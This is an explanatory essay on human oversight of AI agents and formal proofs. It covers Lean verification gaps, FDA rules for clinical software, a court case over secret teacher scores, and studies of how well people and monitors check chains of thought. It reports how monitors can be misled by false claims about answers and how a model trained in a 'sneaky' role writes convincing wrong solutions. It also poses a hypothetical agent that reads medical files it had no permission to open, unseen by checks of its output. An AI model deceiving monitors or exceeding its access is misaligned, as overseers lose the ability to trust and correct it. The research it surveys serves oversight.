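In 2013, Eva Gallardo and Carl Cowen announced a proof of the opposite answer to this problem, but a gap came to light within days and they withdrew it, according to *¿Ha resuelto una inteligencia artificial el problema del subespacio invariante?* (2026), an article on the Spanish mathematics blog Matemáticas y sus fronteras. Lean rules out gaps of that kind, but Anthropic acknowledges in its own files that no machine checks whether the statement in Lean matches the one in the paper.

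Somebody therefore had to compare them. *GCY's audit of the claimed counterexample to the invariant subspace problem* (Go Check Yourself, 2026) traced each term in the formal statement back to its definition and confirmed that the statement was about Hilbert spaces. Mathematicians had already found counterexamples on Banach spaces, a broader class, in the 1980s, so a proof about those would have passed the checker and settled nothing new. The audit also removed the requirement that the subspace be closed, a change that makes the theorem false, and confirmed that Lean then rejected the proof.

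The kernel itself can have faults. Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026), a post on a blog by mathematicians learning Lean, mentions a recent soundness bug, a fault that could allow a checker to accept a false proof. Go Check Yourself reduced this risk by running the proof through three separately written checkers. Xena advises running certain tests on AI-written Lean code before relying on it. In October, OpenAI released 722 mathematics papers, about 45% of them with Lean code, and by mid-November nobody had systematically run those tests on that code.

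Checking a formal proof also doesn't establish that the written proof accompanying it is correct. In *Navier–Stokes Lost in Translation*, Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen (2026) examined OpenAI's proof that solutions to the equations of fluid flow can blow up, and found that the Lean proof did not correspond to the written one. If the formal statement is right, the theorem holds either way, but the Lean check doesn't show whether the written argument works. Asher found smaller mismatches in the Fermat proof, where some intermediate results differ from those in the papers they draw on, though none was a mathematical error. Google DeepMind warns readers of *Formal Papers*, its collection of papers that AI has translated into Lean, that people still need to verify that the formal statements match the originals.

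An overseer could use the same division of labor outside mathematics when the rules are precise enough. Someone could write the disability benefit rules as code, and a checker could confirm that the agent's conclusion about each patient follows from the record. The official would check that the code matches the meaning of the regulations. She would do that once for each rule, and again when the law changed, instead of for each patient.

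### When a doctor can review the basis

American law already applies a test of this kind to software that advises doctors. The 21st Century Cures Act of 2016 exempts some of this software from regulation as a medical device if it meets four conditions. The software must not analyze medical images or signals such as heart traces. It must work with medical information, such as test results or treatment guidelines, and support or give recommendations to a health care professional. Finally, it must let her "independently review the basis" for those recommendations, so that she doesn't rely mainly on the software.

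The Food and Drug Administration's *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026), guidance that is not legally binding, explains how the agency reads the fourth condition. In one example, a program searches a database of clinical studies and ranks chemotherapy drugs for a patient. Few doctors would have time to do that search themselves. The FDA accepts the program if, among other things, it explains how it selected the studies, provides the full reports and points out the ones that best match the patient. The doctor can then check the ranking by reading those reports instead of repeating the search.

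The FDA also holds that software for urgent, critical decisions fails the condition, because a doctor is unlikely to have enough time to review the basis for its recommendations. Urgency also makes people more likely to accept whatever a machine suggests, a tendency called automation bias. The agency doesn't plan to enforce the device rules against a program that predicts a patient's future risk of heart trouble from weight, smoking, blood pressure and a blood test, but it does plan to regulate one that uses the same information to predict trouble in the next 24 hours.

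The FDA's earlier guidance addressed urgency under the third condition. Covington's *5 Key Takeaways from FDA's Revised Clinical Decision Support (CDS) Software Guidance* (2026), a law firm's commentary, says the move makes little practical difference and notes that the FDA still hasn't explained when a decision counts as time-critical. But the new placement is more logical, since a deadline can prevent a doctor from checking advice she is able to understand.

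If software fails the test, the FDA can regulate it as a device, which may mean reviewing it before doctors use it. The law therefore leaves the checking to doctors when they can do it and otherwise gives it to the agency. An employer could divide AI oversight the same way, letting staff approve the steps they can check and sending the rest for specialist testing.

The test is weaker for software built on machine learning. The FDA recommends that developers describe their general approach, their data and the results of clinical studies. But a doctor who reads that a program was right for 95% of patients in a study still can't tell whether it is right about her own patient. The FDA also recommends showing how the program applied its logic to each patient, which is much easier for a program that follows a published guideline. In August 2026, the FDA asked for public comment on how it should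 regulate medical devices that use generative AI.

### The teachers who couldn't check their scores

Houston's school district once rated teachers with software that nobody in the district could check. A private company, SAS, compared the test-score growth of each teacher's students with the state average. It divided the difference by a measure of statistical uncertainty, and teachers who scored below −2 received the lowest of five ratings. The district aimed to retain no more than 15% of the teachers it rated ineffective. The Houston Federation of Teachers sued on behalf of nine teachers in 2014, Education Week (2017) reported.

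SAS treated its method as a trade secret, so teachers could not see how it had calculated their scores. The district did not check the scores and admitted that teachers could not reproduce their own. The teachers' expert witness couldn't reproduce them either, despite having much more access to the code than any teacher. Mistakes were also hard to correct. The district had told teachers that changing one person's information would require rerunning the whole analysis, which could change everyone else's score.

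The *Amended Summary Judgment Opinion* (2017) of the US District Court for the Southern District of Texas allowed the teachers' main claim to go forward. Magistrate Judge Stephen Smith relied on a 1982 case in which two air traffic controllers lost their jobs over drug tests of urine samples that were later destroyed. An appeals court had held that the controllers should have had the chance to test the samples themselves. Smith thought teachers needed a similar chance to test their scores. He was not persuaded that small errors were harmless, since a teacher at −2.01 and one at −1.99 received different ratings. He also held that SAS's trade secrets did not excuse the district. SAS could keep them, but the district then had to stop using secret algorithms to make such decisions.

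Teachers could not check their scores because SAS kept the method secret. With the code and the data, a teacher could have hired someone to repeat the calculation. Smith did not ask whether the teacher could do the statistics herself, in her head or otherwise.

The ruling protected only a teacher's ability to check that her score was accurate. Smith called a score accurate if SAS had calculated it correctly by its own method from the right data. He considered separately whether the score measured good teaching, and sided with the district on that question. He wrote that the Constitution lets governments use "blunt tools" as long as they bear some rational relation to a legitimate goal. A teacher could therefore have confirmed every figure and still lost her job because the score measured teaching poorly. Mathematicians face the same problem when a proof is sound but the formal statement it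 proves isn't what anyone meant.

The two sides settled in October 2017. AFT, the national teachers' union, reported that the settlement ended the use of the scores to dismiss teachers in Houston, because the district had no contractor willing or able to meet the court's standard.

### Decisions without a certificate

The verification view is most useful when a good answer is easy to recognize, which isn't the case for much of an agent's work. The official can check each of the 212 probable matches by opening two records. To look for matches the agent missed, she would need a second program to repeat the comparisons, or a sample of the pairs the agent rejected. If the agent decides which families to contact first, it may give sensible reasons, but she can't confirm that another order would have been worse. She also can't check most forecasts until it is too late to act on them.

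She can sometimes ask for work in a form that is easier to check. For example, the agent could cite a record for every factual statement, or explain why no shorter timetable is possible. But if she accepts only work she can check this way, she loses the agent's help on the questions where she may need it most. She could accept the rest because of the agent's past record, but then she would be trusting the agent rather than checking its work.

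A certificate also doesn't show how the agent got its answer. Suppose the agent produced the hearing timetable after opening medical files it had no permission to read. The official could check every room and interpreter, find no conflict, and never learn about the files unless she looked at the agent's chain of thought or log of actions.

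## What counts as one step, and whether checked steps make a checked whole

All four views sort steps, but none defines a step. The welfare agent's comparison of 60,000 pairs of records is one step if the agent reports it in a single sentence, and 60,000 steps if it lists every pair. A person may be able to do or check a step of one size but not the other, so the choice of description often decides the result of a test.

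### Sixteen words for 255

In *Oasis Tooling*, the chip design case, two courts described the same patent claim at different lengths. The claim has 255 words, by Borella's count, and the Federal Circuit summarized it in 16. Lourie describes a device that analyzes chip designs for similarities and differences, which a human mind can do. His description leaves out the parser, the syntax trees and the digests. Borella compares this to describing a jet engine as a device for making things move, and complains that the court rejected a claim "the patentee never wrote".

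The lower court had worked from a longer description of the claim. Siemens and GlobalFoundries first asked the court to end the case early, arguing that the claim covered only parsing, standardizing and comparing data. That description left out the digests and the requirement that the standard forms play down differences that don't affect the circuit. In 2023, Magistrate Judge Christopher Burke called the question a "tough call" and let the case continue. In 2024 the defendants added "digesting" to their list, and Burke ruled for them.

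The claim had an extra word, but Burke had also interpreted its terms since then. Oasis's lawyer had accepted that removing extra blank spaces was enough to meet the requirement about standard forms, and anyone can see that two sentences match despite an extra space.

Burke also accepted the defendants' argument that people do all four things when they compare documents:

| What the device does | What a person does |
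|---|---|
| Parses a file into syntax trees | Reads |
| Rewrites each cell in a standard form | Ignores differences such as extra spaces |
| Calculates digests with a hash function | Distills |
| Compares the digests | Decides whether two passages make the same point |

The third row relies on two meanings of "digest". A person who digests a passage keeps its meaning and drops the wording, while a hash function computes a digest without using the meaning at all. Burke had firmer support in *PersonalWeb*, where the court had already treated names made from digests as abstract. He conceded that a person might not be able to build a syntax tree in her head, but he didn't think that mattered.

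So a longer description didn't save the claim, partly because Oasis had described most of the device's parts by what they accomplish. Borella calls this habit the "silent killer" of patents. Describing parts this way lets a judge look for a human activity that accomplishes the same thing.

### "I compared the files and found no difference"

A chain of thought can be just as brief. Suppose the state sends the welfare office a new copy of its patient database, and the agent writes: "I compared the files and found no difference." Each file has 60,000 records of about 100 characters. The official could describe the work in at least three ways:

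| Description | Number of steps | Time to repeat by hand |
|---|---|---|
| Compared two files | 1 | Depends on what "compared" means |
| Compared each record with its counterpart | 60,000 | 500 hours, at 30 seconds each |
| Compared each character with its counterpart | 6,000,000 | 69 days without a break, at one a second |

Under the in-principle reading, all three rows are mental. Under the practical reading, an examiner might well class the first row as mental, because a person can look at data and judge it, but the third as something no mind could do. Under the monitoring view, the official has no reason to expect more than one sentence, because none of the comparisons depends on another. Under the verification view, she can check the agent's conclusion in seconds if she has a program that compares files, but she can't check it at all if she can only read what the agent wrote.

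She also doesn't know what the agent counted as a difference. It may have ignored capitalization, which is sensible, or middle names, which could hide a change that matters. She could test the agent's claim if it had said, still in one sentence, that it compared every field in all 60,000 records and ignored only capitalization.

Researchers who study chains of thought don't agree on how big a step is either. Yeadon, Juárez and colleagues (2026), in *The Answer Is Not the Argument*, told models to write physics solutions with "one logical operation per step", and the solutions that contained errors typically had ten to twelve steps. Lee, Agarwal and colleagues (2026), in *ReasoningFlow*, usually count a sentence as a step but split it if its parts serve different purposes, as in "x should be 17, but I should double-check". By that count, one model took an average of 456 steps to solve a competition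 mathematics problem. *The Shape of Overthinking* (2026) counts every line that isn't blank, while the annotators for *Can Large Language Models Detect Errors in Long Chain-of-Thought Reasoning?* (2025) judged whole sections.

An error rate means little without a step size. If 5 of 456 steps are wrong, the rate is about 1%. If someone groups the same text into 46 paragraphs, counts each paragraph as one step, and the errors fall in different paragraphs, the rate is about 11%.

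The problem remains even when the steps are numbered. In a pilot study by Yeadon and colleagues, pairs of annotators agreed 86% of the time on whether a solution contained an error, but only 43% of the time on which step was the first to go wrong.

### The proof nobody could check by hand

In the patent case *PersonalWeb*, the Federal Circuit held that a series of mental processes adds up "only to a multistep mental process". This rule makes sense for performing the steps, because a person with unlimited time who can do each one can do them all in turn. It is less clear that checking each step amounts to checking the whole. Philosophers argued about a related problem after two mathematicians used a computer to prove the four-color theorem in 1976.

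According to the four color theorem, four colors are enough to color any map so that no two neighboring regions match. Kenneth Appel and Wolfgang Haken supposed that some maps need five, and considered the smallest such map. They listed arrangements of regions and showed that this map must contain at least one of them. They also showed that a map containing any of these arrangements can't be the smallest that needs five colors, which is a contradiction. The list had more than a thousand entries, and they needed a computer to check them. *Proofs Versus Experiments* (Secco and Pereira, 2017) repeats Appel's account of an early talk about the proof, where listeners over forty couldn't believe a proof by computer and those under forty couldn't believe one with 700 pages of hand calculations.

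In 1979 the philosopher Thomas Tymoczko argued that the four-color theorem required a new idea of proof. Philosophers had traditionally expected a proof to be surveyable, meaning that a mathematician can look it over and check it. *Mathematics in the age of the reproduction of intelligence* (2026) traces this concern to Wittgenstein, who linked surveyability to being able to reproduce a proof and recognize it as the same one. Nobody could check Appel and Haken's calculations in a lifetime. Tymoczko concluded that mathematicians knew the theorem partly by experiment, because they relied on a machine.

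Teller replied that Tymoczko had confused a proof with the checking of it, since a good mathematician's long proof is still a proof even if Teller can't follow it. Detlefsen and Luker thought that long calculations had always rested partly on experience, whether people or machines did them. Prawitz agreed with Tymoczko that the theorem depends on experience, but added that a computer's report of a proof can deserve more trust than a person's. Prawitz's point is the most useful to an overseer because, even if Teller is right that an unchecked argument can be sound, the overseer still has to decide whether to rely on it.

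Secco and Pereira complain that Tymoczko used "survey" loosely, sometimes for taking in a proof at a glance and sometimes for checking it line by line. To fix this, they use the distinction between local and global surveyability from Bassler's *The surveyability of mathematical proof* (2006). As they explain it, a proof is locally surveyable if a person can check each step, and globally surveyable if she can understand why the steps are enough to prove the theorem. Lamberov's *Three Types of Surveyability of Mathematical Proof* (2024) adds an intermediate kind, in which a reader grasps several elementary steps as a group.

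A mathematician can understand why Appel and Haken's list would prove the four-color theorem without being able to check every entry by hand. An overseer may instead be able to check every step but not notice that the steps leave out some cases. Suppose the welfare agent correctly identifies 212 people who qualify for the benefit and concludes that nobody else does, but it never looked at patients whose parents live in another state. The official could confirm every written step and still sign an incomplete list. She can't find the gap by checking the steps one at a time, because she also has to ask whether they cover all the cases.

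### Ten hours of reading

Suppose an agent writes 200,000 tokens, or about 150,000 words at three-quarters of a word per token. At 240 words a minute, the official would need 10 hours and 25 minutes to read it once without stopping. If the text contains 1,000 steps, that is an average of 37.5 seconds per step, but checking the agent's point about the father's work history would alone take her an afternoon.

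Now suppose that 1% of steps are wrong and that she catches 90% of the wrong ones. Each step then has a 0.1% chance of containing an error that she misses. The chance that she misses no errors in all 1,000 steps is 0.999^1000, or about 37%, so at least one error survives about 63% of the time. To reduce that to 5%, she would have to catch about 99.5% of the errors.

This calculation assumes that errors occur independently and that she misses them independently, but neither is likely. One mistake often causes others, and if she misunderstands a regulation, she may miss every error that involves it. In an extreme case, she catches every error in nine chains of thought out of ten and none in the tenth. The tenth then has about ten missed errors, so the average number of missed errors is the same as before.

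Published measurements can replace some of the other assumptions. Yeadon and colleagues collected 237 solutions by three leading models to physics questions and found a false step in 107 of them. If the correct solutions were about as long as the faulty ones, roughly 5% of steps were wrong, though the questions were unusually difficult. They also asked eight models to find the errors without seeing the right answers. The best, Fable 5, flagged 73% of the faulty solutions. Because this rate is per solution rather than per error, it is only a rough substitute for the official's 90%.

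On the other hand, many errors do no harm. In 24 of the physics solutions, the model reached the right answer despite a false step, and in only two of those did the argument for the answer depend on the mistake. In one of the two, the question was whether a mute on a violin's bridge raises or lowers a certain resonance frequency. The model answered that the frequency falls because the amplitude falls. The frequency does fall, but for a different reason.

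Lee and colleagues found a similar pattern on a larger scale. They had other models divide 1,260 chains of thought into steps, judge whether steps were correct, and mark which earlier steps each one relied on. In the reasoning models they studied, 79.6% of the wrong steps had no link to the final answer, often because the model had abandoned that line of thought. Another 14.4% led to a wrong answer, and 6.0% contributed to a right one.

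The table changes one assumption at a time:

| Assumption | Chance that at least one error survives |
|---|---|
| Original assumptions | 63% |
| She catches every error in 90% of chains of thought and none in the rest | 10% |
| 5% of steps are wrong | 99% |
| She catches 73% of errors | 93% |
| Only errors linked to the answer count | 18% |

The last figure is the most encouraging but probably the least reliable. The models Lee and colleagues studied are now old. The model that marked the links also matched human annotators only moderately well, and a missed link makes a harmful error look harmless. An overseer looking for misconduct may also care about abandoned steps, such as a plan to open files without permission.

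The official could read a sample instead. If only one of the 1,000 steps is wrong and she checks 50 at random, she will miss it 95% of the time, even if she recognizes every error she sees. If ten are wrong, she will miss all ten about 60% of the time. Sampling works better for estimating how common errors are. If all 50 are right, she can be fairly confident that fewer than 6% of the 1,000 are wrong. That may be good enough for matching names, where a few mistakes are tolerable, but not for finding a single payment to the wrong account.

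False alarms also accumulate. A monitor that wrongly flags 1% of correct steps will raise about ten false alarms in 1,000 correct steps. Yeadon and colleagues also had the models check solutions one step at a time, with the later steps hidden. The models missed 42% of the faulty solutions this way, compared with 38% when they read each solution whole. Hiding the conclusion along with the later steps may account for some of the difference, but a monitor that has to stop an agent before it acts won't have the conclusion either.

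### Ways to read less

No sensible overseer would read 150,000 words from beginning to end. People have long made complex arguments manageable by grouping steps and naming the groups. *On the mechanical creation of mathematical concepts* (2025) argues that people invent concepts to keep each part short because they can't reliably follow long chains of reasoning. For example, a mathematician who trusts a lemma, a smaller result used in proving a larger one, can cite it without going through its proof again.

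Structure would help the official too. In the chains of thought that Lee and colleagues studied, a step typically relied on only one or two earlier ones. She could start from the agent's conclusion, work backward, and skip whatever the agent abandoned. *On Rare Nonresonant Regions and Subdiffusive Transport* (2026), a physics paper, similarly recommends checking long machine-written proofs by isolating manageable pieces and rederiving them with familiar methods. But working backward won't show her which searches the agent never made. And if the agent labels a group of steps "confirmed the father's work history", that short description may hide a guess too.

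AI systems also use less of this structure than people do, at least in mathematics. In *Studying proof data with proof theory*, Aryal (2026) measured how much reusing results shortens formal proofs. AI-written proofs achieved 31% of the possible reduction in length, compared with 73% in mathlib, the main library of Lean proofs. *AI has its own style in mathematical proving* (2026) finds that AI proofs tend to cite results from farther back, which probably makes them harder to read.

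Summaries save even more time, since the official could read 1,500 words in about six minutes. Participants in a study for *When the Chain Breaks* (2026) complained that long chains of thought had no summary. But an accurate summary can still leave out everything in dispute, as Lourie's did. A summary is much safer if it contains a complete argument of its own. In May 2026, an OpenAI model disproved a conjecture by Paul Erdős about distances between points. *Verification abundance, adjudication scarcity* (Kallel and El Louadi, 2026) describes how five mathematicians checked a short version of the proof and published it the same day. Other mathematicians could check that version without reading the model's. The official can't expect a summary like that for 60,000 comparisons, because a short text can't contain the evidence for all of them.

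Automatic checks deal best with the accumulation of errors, because a proof checker applies the same rules to the millionth line as to the first. Kallel and El Louadi measured how much people still had to read when OpenAI published ten results with Lean proofs in August 2026. The proofs, which Lean checks, came to 20.6 megabytes, and the statements, which people still have to read, came to 55.6 kilobytes. At six characters a word, the proofs would take roughly 250 hours to read and the statements about 40 minutes.

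The 40 minutes are misleading because the statements contain 218 custom definitions, and an expert has to compare each with the usual meaning. The statement of one disputed result is 223 lines long. Kallel and El Louadi think the right person could read it in an afternoon but would need days to judge it. Four weeks after publication, mathematicians had not settled the dispute.

A very small difference in a statement can change its meaning. Kallel and El Louadi recall a criticism of the formal proof of the Kepler conjecture, which concerns the densest way to pack spheres. The intended statement required one constant that works for every packing, but the formal version allowed a different constant for each packing.

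### Setting the terms of the check

A usable test of what a person can check must specify the size of a step, the time allowed and the tools allowed. Patent law's "pen and paper" rule specifies the tools. The in-principle reading sets no time limit, while the practical reading implies one without giving a figure. Judges and examiners choose the size of a step case by case. Measures based on the model's architecture can define a step precisely as one token, but a single token is usually too small to be right or wrong.

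The welfare office could set all three. It might count each claim about one person, with the record that supports it, as a step. It might allow ten minutes per step and give the official both databases, the regulations and a program for comparing files. She could then confirm that a woman's record shows no benefit. Confirming the conclusion about the father takes an afternoon, so the office would have to allow more time, ask the agent for smaller claims or send the case to a specialist. The 60,000 comparisons would not count as one step, and she would still need a separate matching program for them.

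Time limits also distinguish reasoning that nobody has read yet from reasoning too complex to follow in the time allowed. *The Siren Call of Silicon Leviathan* (2026) discusses a 166-page OpenAI proof that, as far as anyone knows, nobody has read in full, though somebody presumably could given enough time. The essay predicts that AI will soon produce proofs too tangled for anyone to understand in a lifetime, and people couldn't check those under any realistic time limit.

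A tool helps only if the official has a reason to trust it that doesn't depend on the agent. If the agent wrote the matching program, the program may contain the same mistake as the agent's own work. The office should also set the step size before the agent reports, because an official who chooses it afterwards can usually find a description that makes the work sound easy to check, much as the judges did with claim 14.

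## How well people follow and check written reasoning

Even if an office sets the size of a step, the time allowed and the tools, its official may still miss mistakes. Courts don't measure what a mind can do when they rule on it, but researchers have given people models and written reasoning and counted how often they were right. Most participants were lay readers, and most tasks were school arithmetic.

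### Running a model by hand

*The Mythos of Model Interpretability* (Lipton, 2016) calls a model "simulatable" if a person can take its input and parameters and work through every calculation behind a prediction in reasonable time. This is the nearest equivalent of the patent test in AI research. Lipton admits that "reasonable" is subjective, but thinks human cognition is so limited that people could disagree by only a few orders of magnitude. That is still a wide range, since three orders of magnitude is the difference between one minute and nearly 17 hours. Whether a model is simulatable depends more on its size than its type, so a small neural network could be easier to follow than a very deep decision tree (a flow chart of yes-or-no questions).

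In *Assessing the Local Interpretability of Machine Learning Models* (2019), Slack, Friedler and colleagues asked 1,000 people recruited online to work out the yes-or-no answers of three small models: a decision tree, a logistic regression (a weighted sum converted into a probability) and a tiny neural network. A worksheet led participants through the arithmetic for the last two. Participants then had to say what each model's answer would be if one input changed slightly, without a new worksheet to fill in. The researchers analyzed results from the 930 people who passed a simple addition check and said they had really tried.

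| Model | Worked out the answer | Predicted the answer after a change | Got both right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Decision tree | 77% | 77% | 64% |
| Logistic regression | 64% | 62% | 46% |
| Neural network | 60% | 54% | 36% |

Random guessing would score 50% in the first two columns and 25% in the last. If everyone who couldn't run the neural network guessed, only about 20% of participants ran it. Participants' predictions after a change were no better than chance.

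Slack and colleagues also counted the operations each model performed. People took longer as the count rose, and some spent more than half an hour on a neural network. Accuracy clearly fell with the count only for decision trees. Every neural network had more operations than any logistic regression, so the experiment can't show whether people struggled with the networks because of the extra operations or something else. Slack and colleagues suggest that people may have trouble with models of more than about 100 operations.

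Under the in-principle reading, all three models count as mental processes. The practical reading gives no clear answer, because an examiner must say whether a mind is equipped for a task. Nobody has decided whether that means one person in five can do it or nearly everyone can.

### Finding the wrong step

*Improving Human Verification of LLM Reasoning through Interactive Explanation Interfaces* (Zhou, Nguyen and colleagues, 2025) tested how well 125 American undergraduates could check written solutions to school arithmetic problems. All the students had completed a mathematics course beyond high school. Each read ten solutions of four to seven steps and had to say whether each solution was right and, if not, which step was wrong. One problem asks for the area of a bathroom that is ten six-inch tiles wide and twenty long, which is 5 feet by 10 feet, or 50 square feet.

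Students who read ordinary text judged 73.5% of the solutions correctly and picked out the wrong step 66.1% of the time, spending about 65 seconds on each solution. Nine of every ten solutions contained an error, so a student who marked every solution wrong would have judged 90% correctly. The students missed between 18% and 29% of the faulty solutions, depending on how they judged the sound ones, even though they could almost certainly have solved the problems themselves.

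The earlier 1,000-step calculation assumed that the welfare official catches 90% of errors. If she catches 82%, the students' best rate, the chance that she misses at least one rises from 63% to about 84%. She will also see errors much less often than the students did, which may make her less alert to them.

Students seemed to check the same reasoning better when Zhou and colleagues showed it as an interactive diagram. With the diagram, students judged 85.6% of solutions correctly and took slightly less time. The size of the benefit is a little uncertain because the paper reports the same test statistic for accuracy, error location and time, which looks like a copying mistake.

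Plain text did much better in another experiment. Lim, Shin and Hong (2026), in *Do Reasoning Representations Help Humans Evaluate LLM Outputs?*, showed 50 people GPT-5 solutions, which averaged about four steps, in six formats. With plain step-by-step text, participants located 95.5% of the planted errors and raised false alarms on 7.7% of the sound solutions. With the most popular format, which sets out a plan and then carries it out, they located 57.1% of the errors and raised false alarms on 19.2% of the sound solutions. Staff preference is therefore a poor basis for an office's choice of format.

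The 95.5% figure is probably higher than people would achieve in real oversight. Each participant looked for errors in six solutions to the same problem, one in each format. Some solutions had a planted error and others didn't, so participants could have found mistakes by comparing them. Each format's results also come from at most 50 judgments. The two experiments got different results for plain text partly because Zhou and colleagues rearranged one solution, while Lim and colleagues had the model write a new one for each format.

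Reasoning can also persuade people to accept a wrong answer. *Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations* (2026) found that people accepted more of a model's answers when they saw its reasoning or an explanation. With 25 participants in each condition, those who saw the reasoning accepted 64.5% of the answers, and 41.9% of the answers they accepted were wrong. How bad that error rate is depends on how many of the model's answers were wrong overall. If half were wrong, someone accepting answers at random would have an error rate of about 50%.

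*Critical or Compliant?* (2025) found that readers who agreed with a model's verdict noticed fewer flaws in its reasoning. Agreement may make people less careful, or people who miss the flaw may have no reason to disagree. Either way, an official who already expects a family to qualify is a poor choice to check the agent's argument that the family qualifies.

### Guessing what a step depends on

An overseer may also want to know which earlier steps led the model to a later one. If the welfare agent misread one record, for example, she needs to know which of its conclusions to throw out. *Humans Perceive Wrong Narratives from AI Reasoning Texts* (Levy, Elyoseph and Goldberg, 2025) tested whether people can identify those earlier steps by reading the model's reasoning.

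The researchers took 30 chains of thought that two models, DeepSeek-R1 and Qwen3-32B, had written for school arithmetic problems. To test what a target sentence depended on, they deleted one earlier sentence at a time and had the model write the target again. If its meaning changed, the target depended on the deleted sentence. They then showed 80 university graduates 50 multiple-choice questions, each with four earlier sentences, only one of which the target depended on.

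The graduates chose correctly 29% of the time, compared with 25% for guessing, and none of them reached 50%. Neither a background in science or engineering nor spending longer on a question made a significant difference. On half of the questions, at least half of the participants chose the same sentence, but that choice was right only 40% of the time.

One of the questions shows why the test is so hard. The model has to work out how many meters James runs in a week if he runs three 60-meter sprints three times a week. The target sentence is "Each sprint is 60 meters," and the correct choice of earlier sentence is "Hmm, let me break this down step by step." Without that sentence, the model starts to write about what it should find first. A sensible reader would pick the earlier sentence that gives the length of a sprint, but deleting it changes nothing, presumably because the model can still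 read the length in the problem.

The test measures whether people can identify what made the model write a particular sentence next. That cause may have little to do with what supports the answer, so someone could fail the test and still confirm that James runs 540 meters a week. Accuracy was 38% for DeepSeek-R1 and 21% for Qwen3-32B, so the overall figure depends on which models the researchers chose. Still, Levy and colleagues give a good reason not to guess at causes from the text. To find out whether a misread record affected a conclusion, the official should have the agent redo the work with the record corrected.

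### Training a model to be easier to check

Developers can also try to change the reasoning itself. In *Prover-Verifier Games improve legibility of LLM outputs* (2024), Kirchner, Chen and colleagues at OpenAI compared two ways of training a model from the GPT-4 family to solve school arithmetic problems.

The first training method rewarded only correct answers. The model became much more accurate, but its solutions grew longer as it solved each problem several times. Later in training, the solutions became largely unintelligible, though the final answers were still usually right.

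The second way added a much smaller model, the verifier, which learned to predict whether a solution was correct. The larger model earned rewards for convincing the verifier, with correct solutions in its helpful role and incorrect solutions in its sneaky role. The verifier then trained on examples of both kinds of solution, and the process repeated for several rounds.

To test whether this helped people, the team had 75 contractors judge solutions, with 45 seconds for each, and collected 15,983 judgments. The contractors became slower and less accurate as training for correctness alone went on. With the second method, they became faster and more accurate from round to round. By the end, the helpful solutions were as easy to judge as those from before training, and more of them were correct, though fewer than with training for correctness alone. Kirchner and colleagues call this shortfall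 in correct solutions a "legibility tax".

An error in a sneaky solution can be small and still convincing. In one problem, Tom and Jerry have 1,150 square feet to paint, a gallon covers 400 square feet and costs $50, and they split the cost. The model calculates 1,150 divided by 400 as 3.25, rounds up to four gallons and gives each person's share as $100. The correct result is 2.875, so three gallons are enough and each should pay $75. Anyone who can do long division could find this mistake, but a reader with 45 seconds may not redo a division that looks routine.

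Contractors seemed to miss more sneaky errors in later rounds, but the evidence is weak. It comes from a pilot with ten people who saw the rounds in order over a month and may have become more practiced or more tired.

This experiment is also direct evidence of how human readers are affected when a model's wording drifts away from ordinary English, a problem Korbak and colleagues later warned about. It doesn't show how common the problem is today. The high legibility scores that Emmons and colleagues reported in 2025 are somewhat reassuring, but they didn't come from human readers.

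Kirchner and colleagues suggest that a developer could avoid the legibility tax by letting the model reason in any form and then write a separate, readable proof. The proof would suit an official who only wants to check a result, but monitoring for misconduct requires the original reasoning.

### Checking the argument or checking the answer

A monitor that reads a chain of thought may judge the argument by its conclusion. Yeadon and colleagues designed their main experiment to test this. They gave eight monitors the same 237 physics solutions, first without the correct answer and then with it. They measured balanced accuracy, the average of the share of faulty solutions flagged and the share of sound solutions cleared. Guessing would score 0.5.

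Without the correct answer, the monitors averaged 0.637, and the best, Fable 5, scored 0.844. With it, the average rose to 0.796. Nearly all the improvement in catching errors came from solutions that ended in a wrong answer, where the detection rate rose by 30 percentage points. On the 24 solutions with a false step but a right answer, the detection rate fell by 8 points, which could be chance. A rule that compared each solution's final answer with the correct one, without reading the reasoning, would have scored 0.888 overall but caught none of those 24.

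Next, Yeadon and colleagues gave seven of the monitors solutions with wrong answers and told them those answers were known to be correct. The share of these solutions that the monitors flagged was 66 percentage points lower than when they were given the true answer, and 39 points lower than when they were given no answer. In 177 cases, a monitor had found the exact false step when given no answer. Monitors passed the solution in 98 of those cases when told the wrong answer was correct, but in only 2 when given the true answer.

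The opposite lie also misled the monitors. When the team gave them sound solutions along with a wrong answer labeled as correct, the share they flagged rose by 58 percentage points. In 83% of the new false alarms, the monitor reported an error at a specific step in the middle of the argument.

Better monitors were no harder to mislead. Fable 5 flagged 83% of the wrong-answer solutions when it wasn't given an answer, but only 19% after the first lie about the answer. Yeadon and colleagues acknowledge that it isn't irrational to trust an answer that somebody vouches for, but the monitor's verdict is then weaker evidence about the argument. Honest mistakes can mislead a monitor too. Of the 99 benchmark questions the team reviewed closely, 16 had reference answers that were wrong or made no physical sense.

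A monitor can also get a perfect score on a test that doesn't require it to read the reasoning. In *Chain-of-Thought Oversight Requires Separate Evidence for Faithfulness and Monitorability* (2026), a monitor judged all 22 cases correctly, but a rule that looked only at the final answer would have done the same.

The physics errors were ordinary mistakes, so these results don't show how monitors would handle a model that was trying to deceive them. But the welfare office could easily give its monitor false reassurance, as the experimenters did, without meaning to. Suppose a second agent also finds 212 matches, and the official tells the monitor that the number has been confirmed. If both agents skipped the same records, the monitor is less likely to notice the omission than if the official had said nothing.

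### Being able to do a step and noticing a mistake in it

Under the practical reading, the test is only whether a mind can perform a step. The undergraduates' results show that this is a poor guide to whether a person will notice when someone else has performed the step wrongly.

Small language models that solve problems about equally well can also differ in how well they check solutions. *Measuring Weak-to-Strong Legibility of Reasoning Models* (2026) reports that Phi-3-Mini and Llama-3.2-1B each solved about 21% of the problems in a mathematics test. But in judging other models' solutions, Phi had a balanced accuracy of 0.79, while Llama's was 0.50, no better than guessing. On a set of hard science questions, Phi solved slightly more, 27%, but its balanced accuracy in judging solutions was only 0.54, barely better than guessing.

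An official who can do a step can always check it by redoing it without looking at the agent's version, as a defender of the practical reading could argue. But this saves no time, and the welfare office might as well have done the work itself. If she only reads the agent's version, she may miss errors. So even when she can do a step, the office has to decide whether she should redo it or just read it, and if she just reads it, how many missed errors it will accept.

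### What is known about experts

The human readers in these studies were members of the public, students, graduates and contractors. The official knows the benefit rules far better than they knew their material, so she should do better on points of law. There is much less evidence on experts.

Yeadon and colleagues had physicists look for errors in 174 of their solutions and, separately, had two AI models debate where the errors were. The physicists and the models agreed on whether a solution contained an error 79% of the time. When both named a step, they named the same one 51% of the time, compared with about 15% by chance. These figures don't show how often the physicists were right. The lead author settled the disagreements without seeing which side had proposed which label, but had help from other AI models.

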